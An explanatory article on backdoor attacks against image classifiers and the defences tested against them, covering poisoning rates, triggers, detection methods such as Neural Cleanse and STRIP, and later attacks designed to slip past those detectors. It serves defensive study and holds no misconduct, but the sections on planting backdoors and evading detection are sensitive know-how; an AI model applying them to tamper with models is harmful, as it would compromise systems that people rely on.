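# Backdoor attacks and defences in image classifiers, and why defences are tested on a fixed set of attacks

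## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender inspect?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog", "truck" or "stop sign". Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights learned from labelled examples. A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into such a network. The network classifies ordinary pictures about as well as one without a backdoor. But when a picture has a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the network returns a label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class.

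Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*. They trained a network on US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow square on it. The network misclassified 90.3% of the altered stop signs this way. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. They then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

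Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to a picture that fool a network nobody has tampered with. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the weakness instead of having to search for one that already exists.

The defender does not know the trigger, so every defence must assume something about what triggers look like or what they do to a network. Later attackers have built triggers that don't fit these assumptions. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers proposing defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. How much protection these defences give depends on the attacks their designers tested them against.

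### A worked example

Write the training set as $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each a picture and its label, and write $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger to a picture. For a patch, *HAMLOCK* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$T(x) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta$$

Here $\delta$ holds the pixels of the patch, and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The attacker picks $M$ of the $N$ training pairs and replaces each $(x_i, y_i)$ with $(T(x_i), t)$, where $t$ is the target class. The poisoning rate is $M/N$. Other triggers blend a faint second image into the whole picture or warp the picture slightly, and a sample-specific trigger has a different pattern for each picture.

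CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to answer "airplane". They stamp a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in a corner of 150 training pictures of frogs, trucks and cats, and change the labels to "airplane". The poisoning rate is then 0.3%, which is near the low end of what researchers try. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared test suite for attacks and defences, uses five rates between 0.1% and 10%.

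*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) explains why 150 pictures in 50,000 are enough. Training adjusts the weights most strongly in response to examples that the network gets wrong, and it gets a frog labelled "airplane" very wrong. The patch is the only visible feature that the 150 pictures share, so the easiest way to fit them is to associate the patch with the label.

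Researchers describe the result with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the network $f$ labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures, from classes other than the target, that receive the target label:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x))=t \mid y\neq t]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ comes from Turner and colleagues. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), leaves it out of its formula. Without the condition, a trigger with no effect would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test pictures are already airplanes.

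Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, ran the BadNets attack at this rate on ResNet18, a common mid-sized network. The backdoored network and the network without a backdoor both had a clean accuracy of 94.7%, so each labels about 9,470 of the 10,000 test photographs correctly. The backdoored network's ASR was 100%, which means that it labels essentially all of the 9,000 photographs that are not airplanes as "airplane" when the patch is added.

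An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish these two networks because it uses pictures without the trigger, on which both behave normally. A larger test set does not help unless some of its pictures happen to contain the patch. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in a corner that is dark in every clean image, so that no clean test picture could activate the backdoor by accident. A defender also cannot try every patch, because nine colour pixels in one known position can take $256^{27}$ forms, roughly $10^{65}$, although a patch similar to the trigger may sometimes activate the backdoor too.

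Even where clean accuracy does differ, the difference is too small to reveal a backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 5%, or 2,500 pictures, the BadNets model had a clean accuracy of 94.5%. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained that model with other random seeds, its accuracy varied by up to half a point by chance alone. A buyer would also rarely have a clean version of the network for comparison. The perfect ASR does not hold on every dataset. On Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, the same attack reached an ASR of 86.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

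### How the backdoor gets in

The CIFAR-10 attacker changes only the training data. This is realistic when people collect pictures from the web or from contributors they cannot vet.

An attacker who runs the training can do more. Gu and colleagues considered a company that sends its network design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on the company's own held-out pictures. The trainer can poison the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or shape what the network learns. For instance, the trainer can damp any internal channel that responds too strongly to the trigger, which leaves less for an inspector to find.

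An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights of a finished network by hand. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this on four datasets and four network designs and kept the ASR above 96% throughout. They argue that direct editing gives the attacker more freedom than poisoning does, which the attacker can use to evade defences. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes an attack that flips selected bits of the weights in a computer's memory. These attacks involve no poisoned pictures, so a search of the training data would find nothing.

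Of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compared, five only poison data, four also control training, and one modifies a finished model. More rarely, a backdoor sits in the design of the network itself, for example in a doctored activation function. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes backdoors of this kind.

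### False labels and true ones

The attack on CIFAR-10 above is a dirty-label attack, because 150 pictures have plainly wrong labels. A person who looked at them would notice, but would first have to find them. Turner and colleagues tried a crude filter on a training set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. They trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, used it to score how plausible each picture's label was, and inspected the pictures with the lowest scores. About 20 of the lowest-scoring 300 or so were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned picture on average. The filter found only a fifth of the poisoned pictures, but a single stamped frog labelled "bird" is enough to make an inspector suspicious.

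A clean-label attack avoids this by leaving every label correct. The attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so an airplane with a patch is still labelled "airplane". When Turner and colleagues poisoned up to a quarter of the target class's images this way, the ASR passed 50% for only one class, because the network can recognise an airplane by its wings without using the patch. They then made the pictures harder to classify before adding the patch. One method adds a small adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate network, that still leaves the airplane recognisable to a person. The other uses an image generator to shift the picture part of the way towards another class. Both methods weaken the natural cues, so the network relies on the patch instead.

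*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still reach a lower ASR. The attacker can also poison only one class, which limits the poisoning rate to 1% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. The disadvantage varies by attack and dataset, though. Tajalli and colleagues found that Narcissus, a later clean-label attack, reached an ASR of 98.9% on CIFAR-10 but only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

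### What the defender has to work with

People who train their own network can examine the data, the weights and the course of training. People who download a finished network from a public repository have the weights and usually not the data. A customer of an online service can send in pictures and read the answers, and detection under that limit is called black-box detection. (Its opposite, "white-box", is a looser term. Abad and colleagues use it for access to the model, the training process and the data together, Abbasi and colleagues for the internals "and/or" the data.)

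Defenders may also lack clean pictures that they trust. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) notes that most earlier methods for removing a backdoor from a finished network assume clean data amounting to 5% of the training set, which would be 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. A laboratory can easily supply that many, but a firm that bought a network because it had no data might struggle to. The paper proposes a method that needs only the model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) also needs no pictures. The defender feeds inputs straight into the network's final part, its head, and reads the raw output scores without seeing any weights.

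Defences also differ in when they act. Before training, a defender can clean the data. During training, they can change the procedure to make the network less likely to learn the trigger. After training, they can examine the finished network or screen the pictures that reach it. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work after training and 33% during it, leaving very few that work before it. They consider this a poor allocation of effort, because a defender who acts late has to assume that the attack has already succeeded. Reese and colleagues argue for late defences because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Both points seem right for different defenders, since someone who never receives the training data can't clean it.

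Four separate tasks go under the name of defence.

| Task | When | What the defender examines | What success means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding poisoned data | Before or during training | The training set | Catching the stamped pictures without throwing out many good ones |
| Flagging a model | Usually after training | Weights, internal responses or answers to queries | The right verdict on honest and backdoored models alike |
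| Flagging an input | While the model is in use | Each incoming picture | Stopping triggered pictures and letting the rest through |
| Removing a backdoor | Usually after training | The model, often with some clean pictures | A low ASR with clean accuracy intact |

A good result on one task is weak evidence of success on the others. In the CIFAR-10 example, a data filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures would discard about 500 good pictures to catch at most 150 bad ones, which is a tolerable loss. A screen with the same error rate on a busy online service would constantly reject legitimate customers. Flagging a model requires a single yes-or-no answer, and is called post-training detection when the defender has the finished model but not its training data. A "yes" does not identify the trigger or repair the model. TrojAI began with detection alone and added removal later, partly because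 discarding an expensive model is often impractical.

### Three places to look

A backdoor can leave traces in the picture (input space), in the network's internal representation of the picture (feature space), and in the weights (parameter space).

In input space, the defender inspects pixels. The 3×3 patch drastically changes nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph, while a blended trigger slightly changes nearly all of them.

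In feature space, a picture is represented by numbers the network computes from its pixels. Just before classifying a picture, ResNet18 reduces it to a list of 512 such numbers, called its features, and pictures of the same class tend to get similar lists. The network classifies both triggered frogs and real airplanes as "airplane", but their features may differ noticeably. Gu and colleagues found a similar difference in their traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active when the trigger was present and inactive otherwise.

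Parameter space consists of the network's weights, often grouped into channels, the units of a layer that each respond to one sort of pattern. A further experiment showed that the neurons in the traffic-sign network contributed to the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the network's final layers for Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model would, and accuracy was 61.6% on triggered signs, against 74.9% on clean ones. When they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

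A defender can inspect a network's weights without any images, but needs images to study its features, because the network computes features only when it processes an input. Tajalli and colleagues call the spaces "three views of the same backdoor", and in their measurements an attack that is hard to see in one space is often easy to see in another.

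## How do the early defences work, and what do they assume?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published six defences that later papers still use as baselines for new attacks and defences. Two search the training data, one changes the training procedure, two work on the trained network, and one screens incoming images. Most of their assumptions about the trigger were reasonable for the stickers and small patches that attackers used at the time.

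### Poisoned pictures stand apart in feature space

In the CIFAR-10 example, the pictures labelled "airplane" are 5,000 real airplanes and 150 stamped frogs, trucks and cats. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argued in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that a network trained on such a mixture gives the two groups different features. Training strengthens the network's response to the patch, which moves the stamped pictures away from the airplanes in feature space. Researchers use the term latent separability for the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinguishable groups in feature space.

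The defender first trains a network on the whole dataset, poison included. For each label they compute the average feature list $\bar R$, subtract it from the features $R(x_i)$ of every picture, and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each picture then gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. To decide how many to delete, the defender must guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures in a class and multiply it by one and a half.

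The direction $v$ is useful because a small group far from the others stretches the data along the line between the two groups' averages. Tran and colleagues give a condition under which this works. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, that clean and poisoned features have averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. A cut-off along $v$ then misplaces less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group if

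$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With 150 poisoned pictures among 5,150, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.9%, and the guarantee requires the averages to be about 14 standard deviations apart. At 10% poison, 7.7 standard deviations is enough. So the requirement is harder to meet when the attacker poisons fewer pictures. The method can still succeed when the averages are closer than the guarantee requires.

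Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers shaped like a single pixel, an X or an L, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to the target class. In their main results, the backdoored networks gave the target label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered pictures. After deletion and retraining, the highest rate was 8.3%, and a network trained on clean data gave the target label to 8.0% of pictures with that same trigger. In the worst case, the method left 57 of 250 poisoned pictures in the data, but the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work because the signal was too weak.

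Spectral Signatures removes pictures whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender can't use it to find out if an attack took place. With the limit on poisoned pictures set at 250 per class, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes. If the attacker poisoned 250, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed pictures are clean. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, so removing them did little harm here.

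Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, made the same assumption and added a way to reach a verdict. They reasoned that a network classifies a real airplane by its airplane features, but a stamped frog by its frog features and the patch together, so the last hidden layer should respond differently to the two. The defender trains on the untrusted data, records this layer's responses to every picture, and separates them by label. The defender then compresses the responses to each picture to ten numbers and uses k-means to divide each class into two clusters.

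K-means produces two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender needs a further test. The defender can compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was less reliable, because two of ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 or below and some clean ones scored 0.11. Chen and colleagues preferred a slower test, in which the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the pictures in that cluster. If the new network classifies most of the pictures labelled "airplane" as frogs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

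On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the clustering sorted 99.97% of pictures correctly when 10% of the data was poison, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It made no errors on US traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, although the clusters could have followed the digits instead of the poison. These are large shares of poison, though. The 150 pictures in the CIFAR-10 example make up only 2.9% of their class, and k-means might not isolate so small a group. The retraining test also relies on false labels. In a clean-label attack the suspect pictures really are airplanes, so a new network would probably classify them as airplanes and the cluster would pass the test.

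Doubts about latent separability came early. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that Spectral Signatures found no poisoned pictures for most of the class pairs in its tests, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering can fail on a trigger as subtle as one pixel. Both methods have nevertheless been used beyond images. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) used them to test an attack on models that process program code, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) refined Spectral Signatures for code models.

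### The network learns poisoned pictures faster

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, looked at training instead. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the given label. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones. For six of them, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data. They argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs more poisoned pictures.

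Anti-Backdoor Learning identifies two problems with simply deleting the pictures that have the lowest loss early in training. First, the network learns some poisoned pictures slowly, which the average loss hides. Deletion would miss these, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Second, if the defender waits longer, many clean pictures also reach a low loss. The method therefore widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean pictures, then uses the few poisoned pictures it has found to undo the effect of the others.

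For the first 20 of 100 passes, the defender replaces the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Training lowers a picture's loss as usual until it falls below 0.5, then flips the sign so that the loss is pushed back up. With the standard loss function, a loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the picture's label a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean pictures stays around this level, but the network learns many poisoned pictures so fast that their loss falls below it anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which is 500 pictures for CIFAR-10.

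In the remaining passes, the defender trains normally on the other 99%, called $\hat D_c$ below, and in reverse on the isolated 1%, called $\hat D_b$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_b}[\ell]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated pictures, which weakens the association between the trigger and the target class even though most of the poisoned pictures are still in the larger group. This stage also assumes that the trigger leads to one particular class.

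Li and colleagues tested the method against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for the undefended backdoored networks and 89.1% for a network trained on clean data. The ASR fell to 3.0% for BadNets, but only to 16.2% for Blend (which uses a blended trigger), 18.5% for Dynamic (which uses sample-specific triggers) and 29.8% for Composite. Li and colleagues suspect that a blended trigger is hard to isolate because it resembles the background patterns in clean photographs.

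In these experiments the attacker poisoned 5,000 pictures and the defender isolated 500. If the attacker poisoned only 150, at least 350 of the isolated pictures would be clean, and the reverse training would act mostly on clean data. When half of the training set was poisoned, the method still kept the ASR at 27.3% or below for all four attacks that Li and colleagues tried.

They also checked how well Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures could pick out the same 1%. Both did well on two attacks, including BadNets, and poorly on four others.

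### Backdoor neurons are idle on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that responded to the sticker and were otherwise inactive. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found similar neurons in a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, and used this finding to remove backdoors from trained models. They assume that the defender has outsourced the training and has the returned weights and some clean inputs.

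The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer. They delete the least active neuron, then the next, and stop when clean accuracy has fallen too far. The first neurons deleted typically respond to neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so deleting them weakens the backdoor while barely reducing clean accuracy. In the three networks, the backdoor collapsed only after the defender deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level, so the networks had a lot of spare capacity for an attacker to use.

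Pruning alone, stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. But Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker who expects pruning. This attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then puts the idle ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. On the face network, the backdoor began to fail only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

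A defender can also fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further on clean data. Fine-tuning changes only neurons that clean inputs activate, so it can leave an ordinary backdoor intact, because its neurons are mostly idle on those inputs. On traffic signs, fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%. Fine-Pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning, so that pruning removes backdoors hidden in idle neurons and fine-tuning can alter those hidden in active ones.

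The combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on faces and to 2% or less on speech, both for the ordinary attacker and for the attacker who expected pruning. On traffic signs, the success rates were still 28.8% and 36.6%, respectively. The traffic-sign attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points.

Liu and colleagues attacked their own defence in the paper that proposed it, and acknowledged that they could not rule out a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues later ran Fine-Pruning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 99.98%, so the idle-neuron assumption may be less general than the results on the three networks suggested.

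### The trigger is small and the same for every picture

Fine-Pruning repairs a network without establishing whether it has a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to detect one. Getting a clean network to classify pictures of every other class as airplanes should take a large change to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor that targets the airplane class. The defender can therefore search for the smallest change that works for each class, which is called trigger inversion, and check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

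The candidate trigger follows the earlier patch formula for $T(x)$, with pixels $\delta$ and mask $m$, except that each value of the mask can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a possible target class $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \ell\big(t, f(T(x))\big) + \lambda \lvert m\rvert$$

over a set of clean pictures $x$. The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the altered pictures to class $t$. The second penalises the mask norm $\lvert m\rvert$, the sum of the mask's values, so an opaque 3×3 patch has a norm of 9. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger worked on more than 99% of the pictures. The same $m$ and $\delta$ must work for all of them, which is how the assumption of a fixed trigger enters the method.

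The defender repeats the search for every class and looks for an unusually low norm. Wang and colleagues measure this with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To compute it, the defender finds the median of the norms, takes each norm's distance from that median, and then takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of class $t$ is

$$\text{index}_t = \frac{\big\lvert\, \lvert m_t\rvert - \text{median} \,\big\rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

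The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. A class with a norm below the median and an index above 2 counts as a backdoor target.

Take an invented ten-class network. Nine classes have mask norms of 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90 and 94, and the target class, which the attacker reaches with a small patch, has a norm of 12. The median of the ten is 81. The distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 69, so the MAD is 6. The index of the target class is

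$$\frac{81-12}{1.4826\times 6} \approx 7.8$$

which is far above 2, and the defender rejects the network. Now suppose that the attacker uses a large, faint trigger instead. A second image blended over all 1,024 pixels at about 7% opacity has a mask norm of about 75. If the search finds nothing smaller, the median is still 81, the MAD is 5.5, and the index is

$$\frac{81-75}{1.4826\times 5.5} \approx 0.7$$

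The network passes the defender's test, and the target class no longer even has the lowest norm, because one of the clean classes has a norm of 70. The backdoor may work as well as before, but the defender measured the size of the trigger, and this trigger is no smaller than the change needed to reach an ordinary class.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. Four had a BadNets backdoor triggered by a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture, on tasks ranging from recognising digits to recognising faces in a dataset of 1,283 people. The other two were backdoored with an attack whose trigger is designed to activate chosen neurons, and their triggers covered 7% of the picture. The index was above 3 for all six networks and below 2 for all the clean versions.

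The threshold of 2 also produced false alarms. Besides the real target, it flagged 23 clean classes in the 1,283-person network and one in another network. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall that far below the median by chance, or about 29 of 1,283, which is close to the number flagged. Chance can't be the whole explanation, because the clean version of the same network had no class above the threshold. Under the same assumption, a ten-class network would have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

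The recovered triggers often resembled the real ones. On the digits, the search returned a mask with a norm of 12 for a 4×4 square, in the same corner as the real trigger. But for one of the two neuron-targeting backdoors, it returned a pattern in a different place with a norm of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. A network may respond to a much smaller pattern than the one the attacker trained into it, so a large trigger does not guarantee that a backdoor will escape detection.

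On German traffic signs, however, Wang and colleagues enlarged the square step by step and found that beyond 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 picture, its norm could not be distinguished from those of the clean classes, as in the invented example. They expected people to notice triggers that large, but allowed that an attacker might find less obvious ones. They identified two further limits. If the attacker plants separate triggers for many classes, low norms stop being unusual, and on the traffic signs the index became unreliable once more than 8 of 43 classes were targets. The basic search also misses a trigger that works only on pictures from certain classes. The defender can search every pair of source and target class, but this multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Even the basic search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 faces, although an early-stopping shortcut reduced this to 1.3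 hours.

### The trigger still dominates when pictures are blended

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, screen individual pictures while the network is in use. If someone blends a clean frog with a truck, then with a cat, then with a ship, the network's answers should vary. If the frog carries a trigger, the answer should be "airplane" every time. STRIP makes 100 such blends for each incoming picture, using clean pictures that the defender has kept back, and measures how uncertain the network is about them:

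$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives class $i$ for blend $n$, $N$ is the number of blends and $M$ is the number of classes. $H$ is the average entropy, and a low value suggests a trigger. The formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not whether the blends receive the same label. Low uncertainty and a shared label usually occur together, because a blend of, for example, a frog and a truck is ambiguous.

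The defender sets the cut-off using only clean pictures. They compute $H$ for each one, assume the values are normally distributed, and choose the value below which, say, 1% of clean pictures fall. On CIFAR-10 with one trigger, clean pictures had an average entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, giving a cut-off of 0.28. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 triggered pictures, and none had an entropy above the cut-off. They also missed none on German traffic signs. On MNIST with a small square as the trigger, they missed 1.85% of triggered pictures at the same 1% false-alarm rate, more than the overall figure of under 1% in the paper's abstract.

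STRIP needs only the network's output probabilities, so a customer of an online service could use it if the service returns them. It also does not require the trigger to be small. Gao and colleagues blended a cartoon cat over entire CIFAR-10 pictures at 70% transparency, the kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse struggles with, and STRIP separated clean from triggered pictures perfectly. The margin was small, though. The lowest clean entropy was 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024. On the traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added only about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6.

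The method assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked on seven CIFAR-10 classes, with an average attack success rate of 98.2%, but reached only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. Triggered and clean pictures still had different entropy distributions, but a defender would need examples of triggered pictures to use that difference. Gao and colleagues had excluded triggers that work only on some classes from the attacks they aimed to stop, and left them to future work.

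The small patch in the CIFAR-10 example fits most of these assumptions. A faint trigger that covers the whole picture and changes from one picture to the next violates at least the last two.

| Defence | Stage | Access needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Data cleaning, then retraining | Training set, features, and a limit on the number of poisoned pictures | Poisoned pictures lie far from clean ones along one direction in feature space |
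| Activation Clustering | Data cleaning, then retraining or repair | Training set and features | Poisoned and clean pictures with the same label form two clusters in feature space |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | During training | Training set and control of training | The network learns poisoned pictures faster, and the trigger leads to one class |
| Fine-Pruning | After training | Weights and clean inputs | Backdoor neurons are idle on clean inputs, or fine-tuning can change them |
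| Neural Cleanse | After training | Weights and clean pictures | The trigger is small, the same for all pictures, and targets only a few classes |
| STRIP | While the model is in use | Output probabilities and clean pictures | The trigger works on pictures of any class and still dominates after blending |

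## How did later attacks break those assumptions?

Researchers had published a trigger that covers the whole picture before the first of these six defences appeared. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* came out in December 2017, a few months after BadNets. It describes a weak attacker, who can add a few poisoned examples to the training set but has no direct access to the network. It introduced the attack that later papers call Blend, which faintly mixes a second image, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into each poisoned picture.

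On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that the BadNets patch changed the most affected pixel value by 81% of the possible range, compared with 19% for Blend. But Blend's total change across the image was 17 times as large. Blend therefore violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small, but this does not reliably hide it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) lists Blend alongside BadNets among the attacks that methods like Neural Cleanse handle well.

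### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

BadNets and Blend both put false labels on the poisoned pictures. The clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues (2019) kept the correct labels, and so did SIG, which *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) describes. SIG overlays regular light and dark stripes on pictures of the target class, and the stripes are easy to see.

Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2022, has a subtler trigger. The attacker optimises a pattern to exploit features of the target class. If that class is "airplane", for example, a network already responds to the trigger somewhat as it would to an airplane. The attacker can also make the trigger weaker in training than when using the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Tajalli and colleagues, the trigger changed pixel values by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels in the training pictures, and by up to 48 when the attacker used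 the backdoor.

Narcissus also challenges the assumption of latent separability, because its poisoned pictures really are airplanes and should have similar features to the other airplanes. Tajalli and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the score was −0.007 for Narcissus and 0.355 for BadNets, and both attacks had an ASR of almost 100%. At 5%, where the attacker alters half of the airplanes, Narcissus scored 0.491, nearly the same as BadNets at 0.507. A clean-label attack can therefore be hard to detect in feature space when it poisons few pictures, but it may become easier to detect when it poisons many.

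### A different trigger for every picture

Blend, SIG and Narcissus each use one fixed pattern. In March 2020, *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* let the trigger take several patterns and appear in several places. But a pattern that worked on one picture still worked on others, so a defender could test a suspected trigger by adding it to clean pictures.

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, removed that possibility seven months later. They trained a second network, a generator, that looks at a picture and produces a trigger for it alone. Write $T_j$ for the operation that adds the trigger made for picture $x_j$. The classifier $f$ has to satisfy two conditions:

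$$f(T_i(x_i)) = t, \qquad f(T_j(x_i)) = y_i \quad \text{for } j \neq i$$

The first condition is the usual backdoor. The second requires the classifier to give the correct label $y_i$ when a picture carries a trigger made for a different picture. To enforce this, Nguyen and Tran also trained the classifier on pictures with mismatched triggers and correct labels. They penalised the generator for making similar triggers for dissimilar pictures, since otherwise it ends up producing one universal trigger. The generator and the classifier are trained together, so this attacker must control the training.

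On CIFAR-10, the attack had an ASR of 99.3%, and the backdoored classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.7%. When a picture carried a trigger made for another picture, the classifier gave the correct label 88.2% of the time, so mismatched triggers still lowered accuracy somewhat.

These triggers violate Neural Cleanse's assumption that one pattern works on every picture. Nguyen and Tran found that its anomaly index stayed below 2 on all three datasets they tried. They also report that the attack evades STRIP, presumably because blending in a second picture spoils the match between the first picture and its trigger. When they pruned idle neurons, as Fine-Pruning does, clean accuracy was never much higher than the ASR. Abbasi and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that classical data-cleaning and trigger-reconstruction methods work against reusable patches but work poorly against sample-specific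 triggers.

### Triggers that move or round pixels

All of these attacks add something to the picture. In *WaNet*, published in February 2021, Nguyen and Tran instead bent the picture slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. The attacker fixes a smooth field of small shifts, $M$, and the pixel at each position $p$ takes its value from a point nearby:

$$T(x)(p) = x(p + M(p))$$

No single mask and pattern in the earlier patch formula can reproduce warping in every picture, because the change at each pixel depends on the pixels around it. Nguyen and Tran argued that all earlier defences assumed a patch, and that warping breaks this assumption.

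Neural Cleanse nevertheless detected the first version of Nguyen and Tran's attack. The network had learned small pixel-level artefacts left by the warping rather than the warp itself, and a search over patterns could find those artefacts. Nguyen and Tran then added correctly labelled pictures with other, random warps to the training set, so that only the attacker's warp would activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had an ASR of 99.6% and a clean accuracy of 94.2%, and it labelled 93.6% of randomly warped pictures correctly. The backdoor also worked on pictures that they displayed on a screen and photographed.

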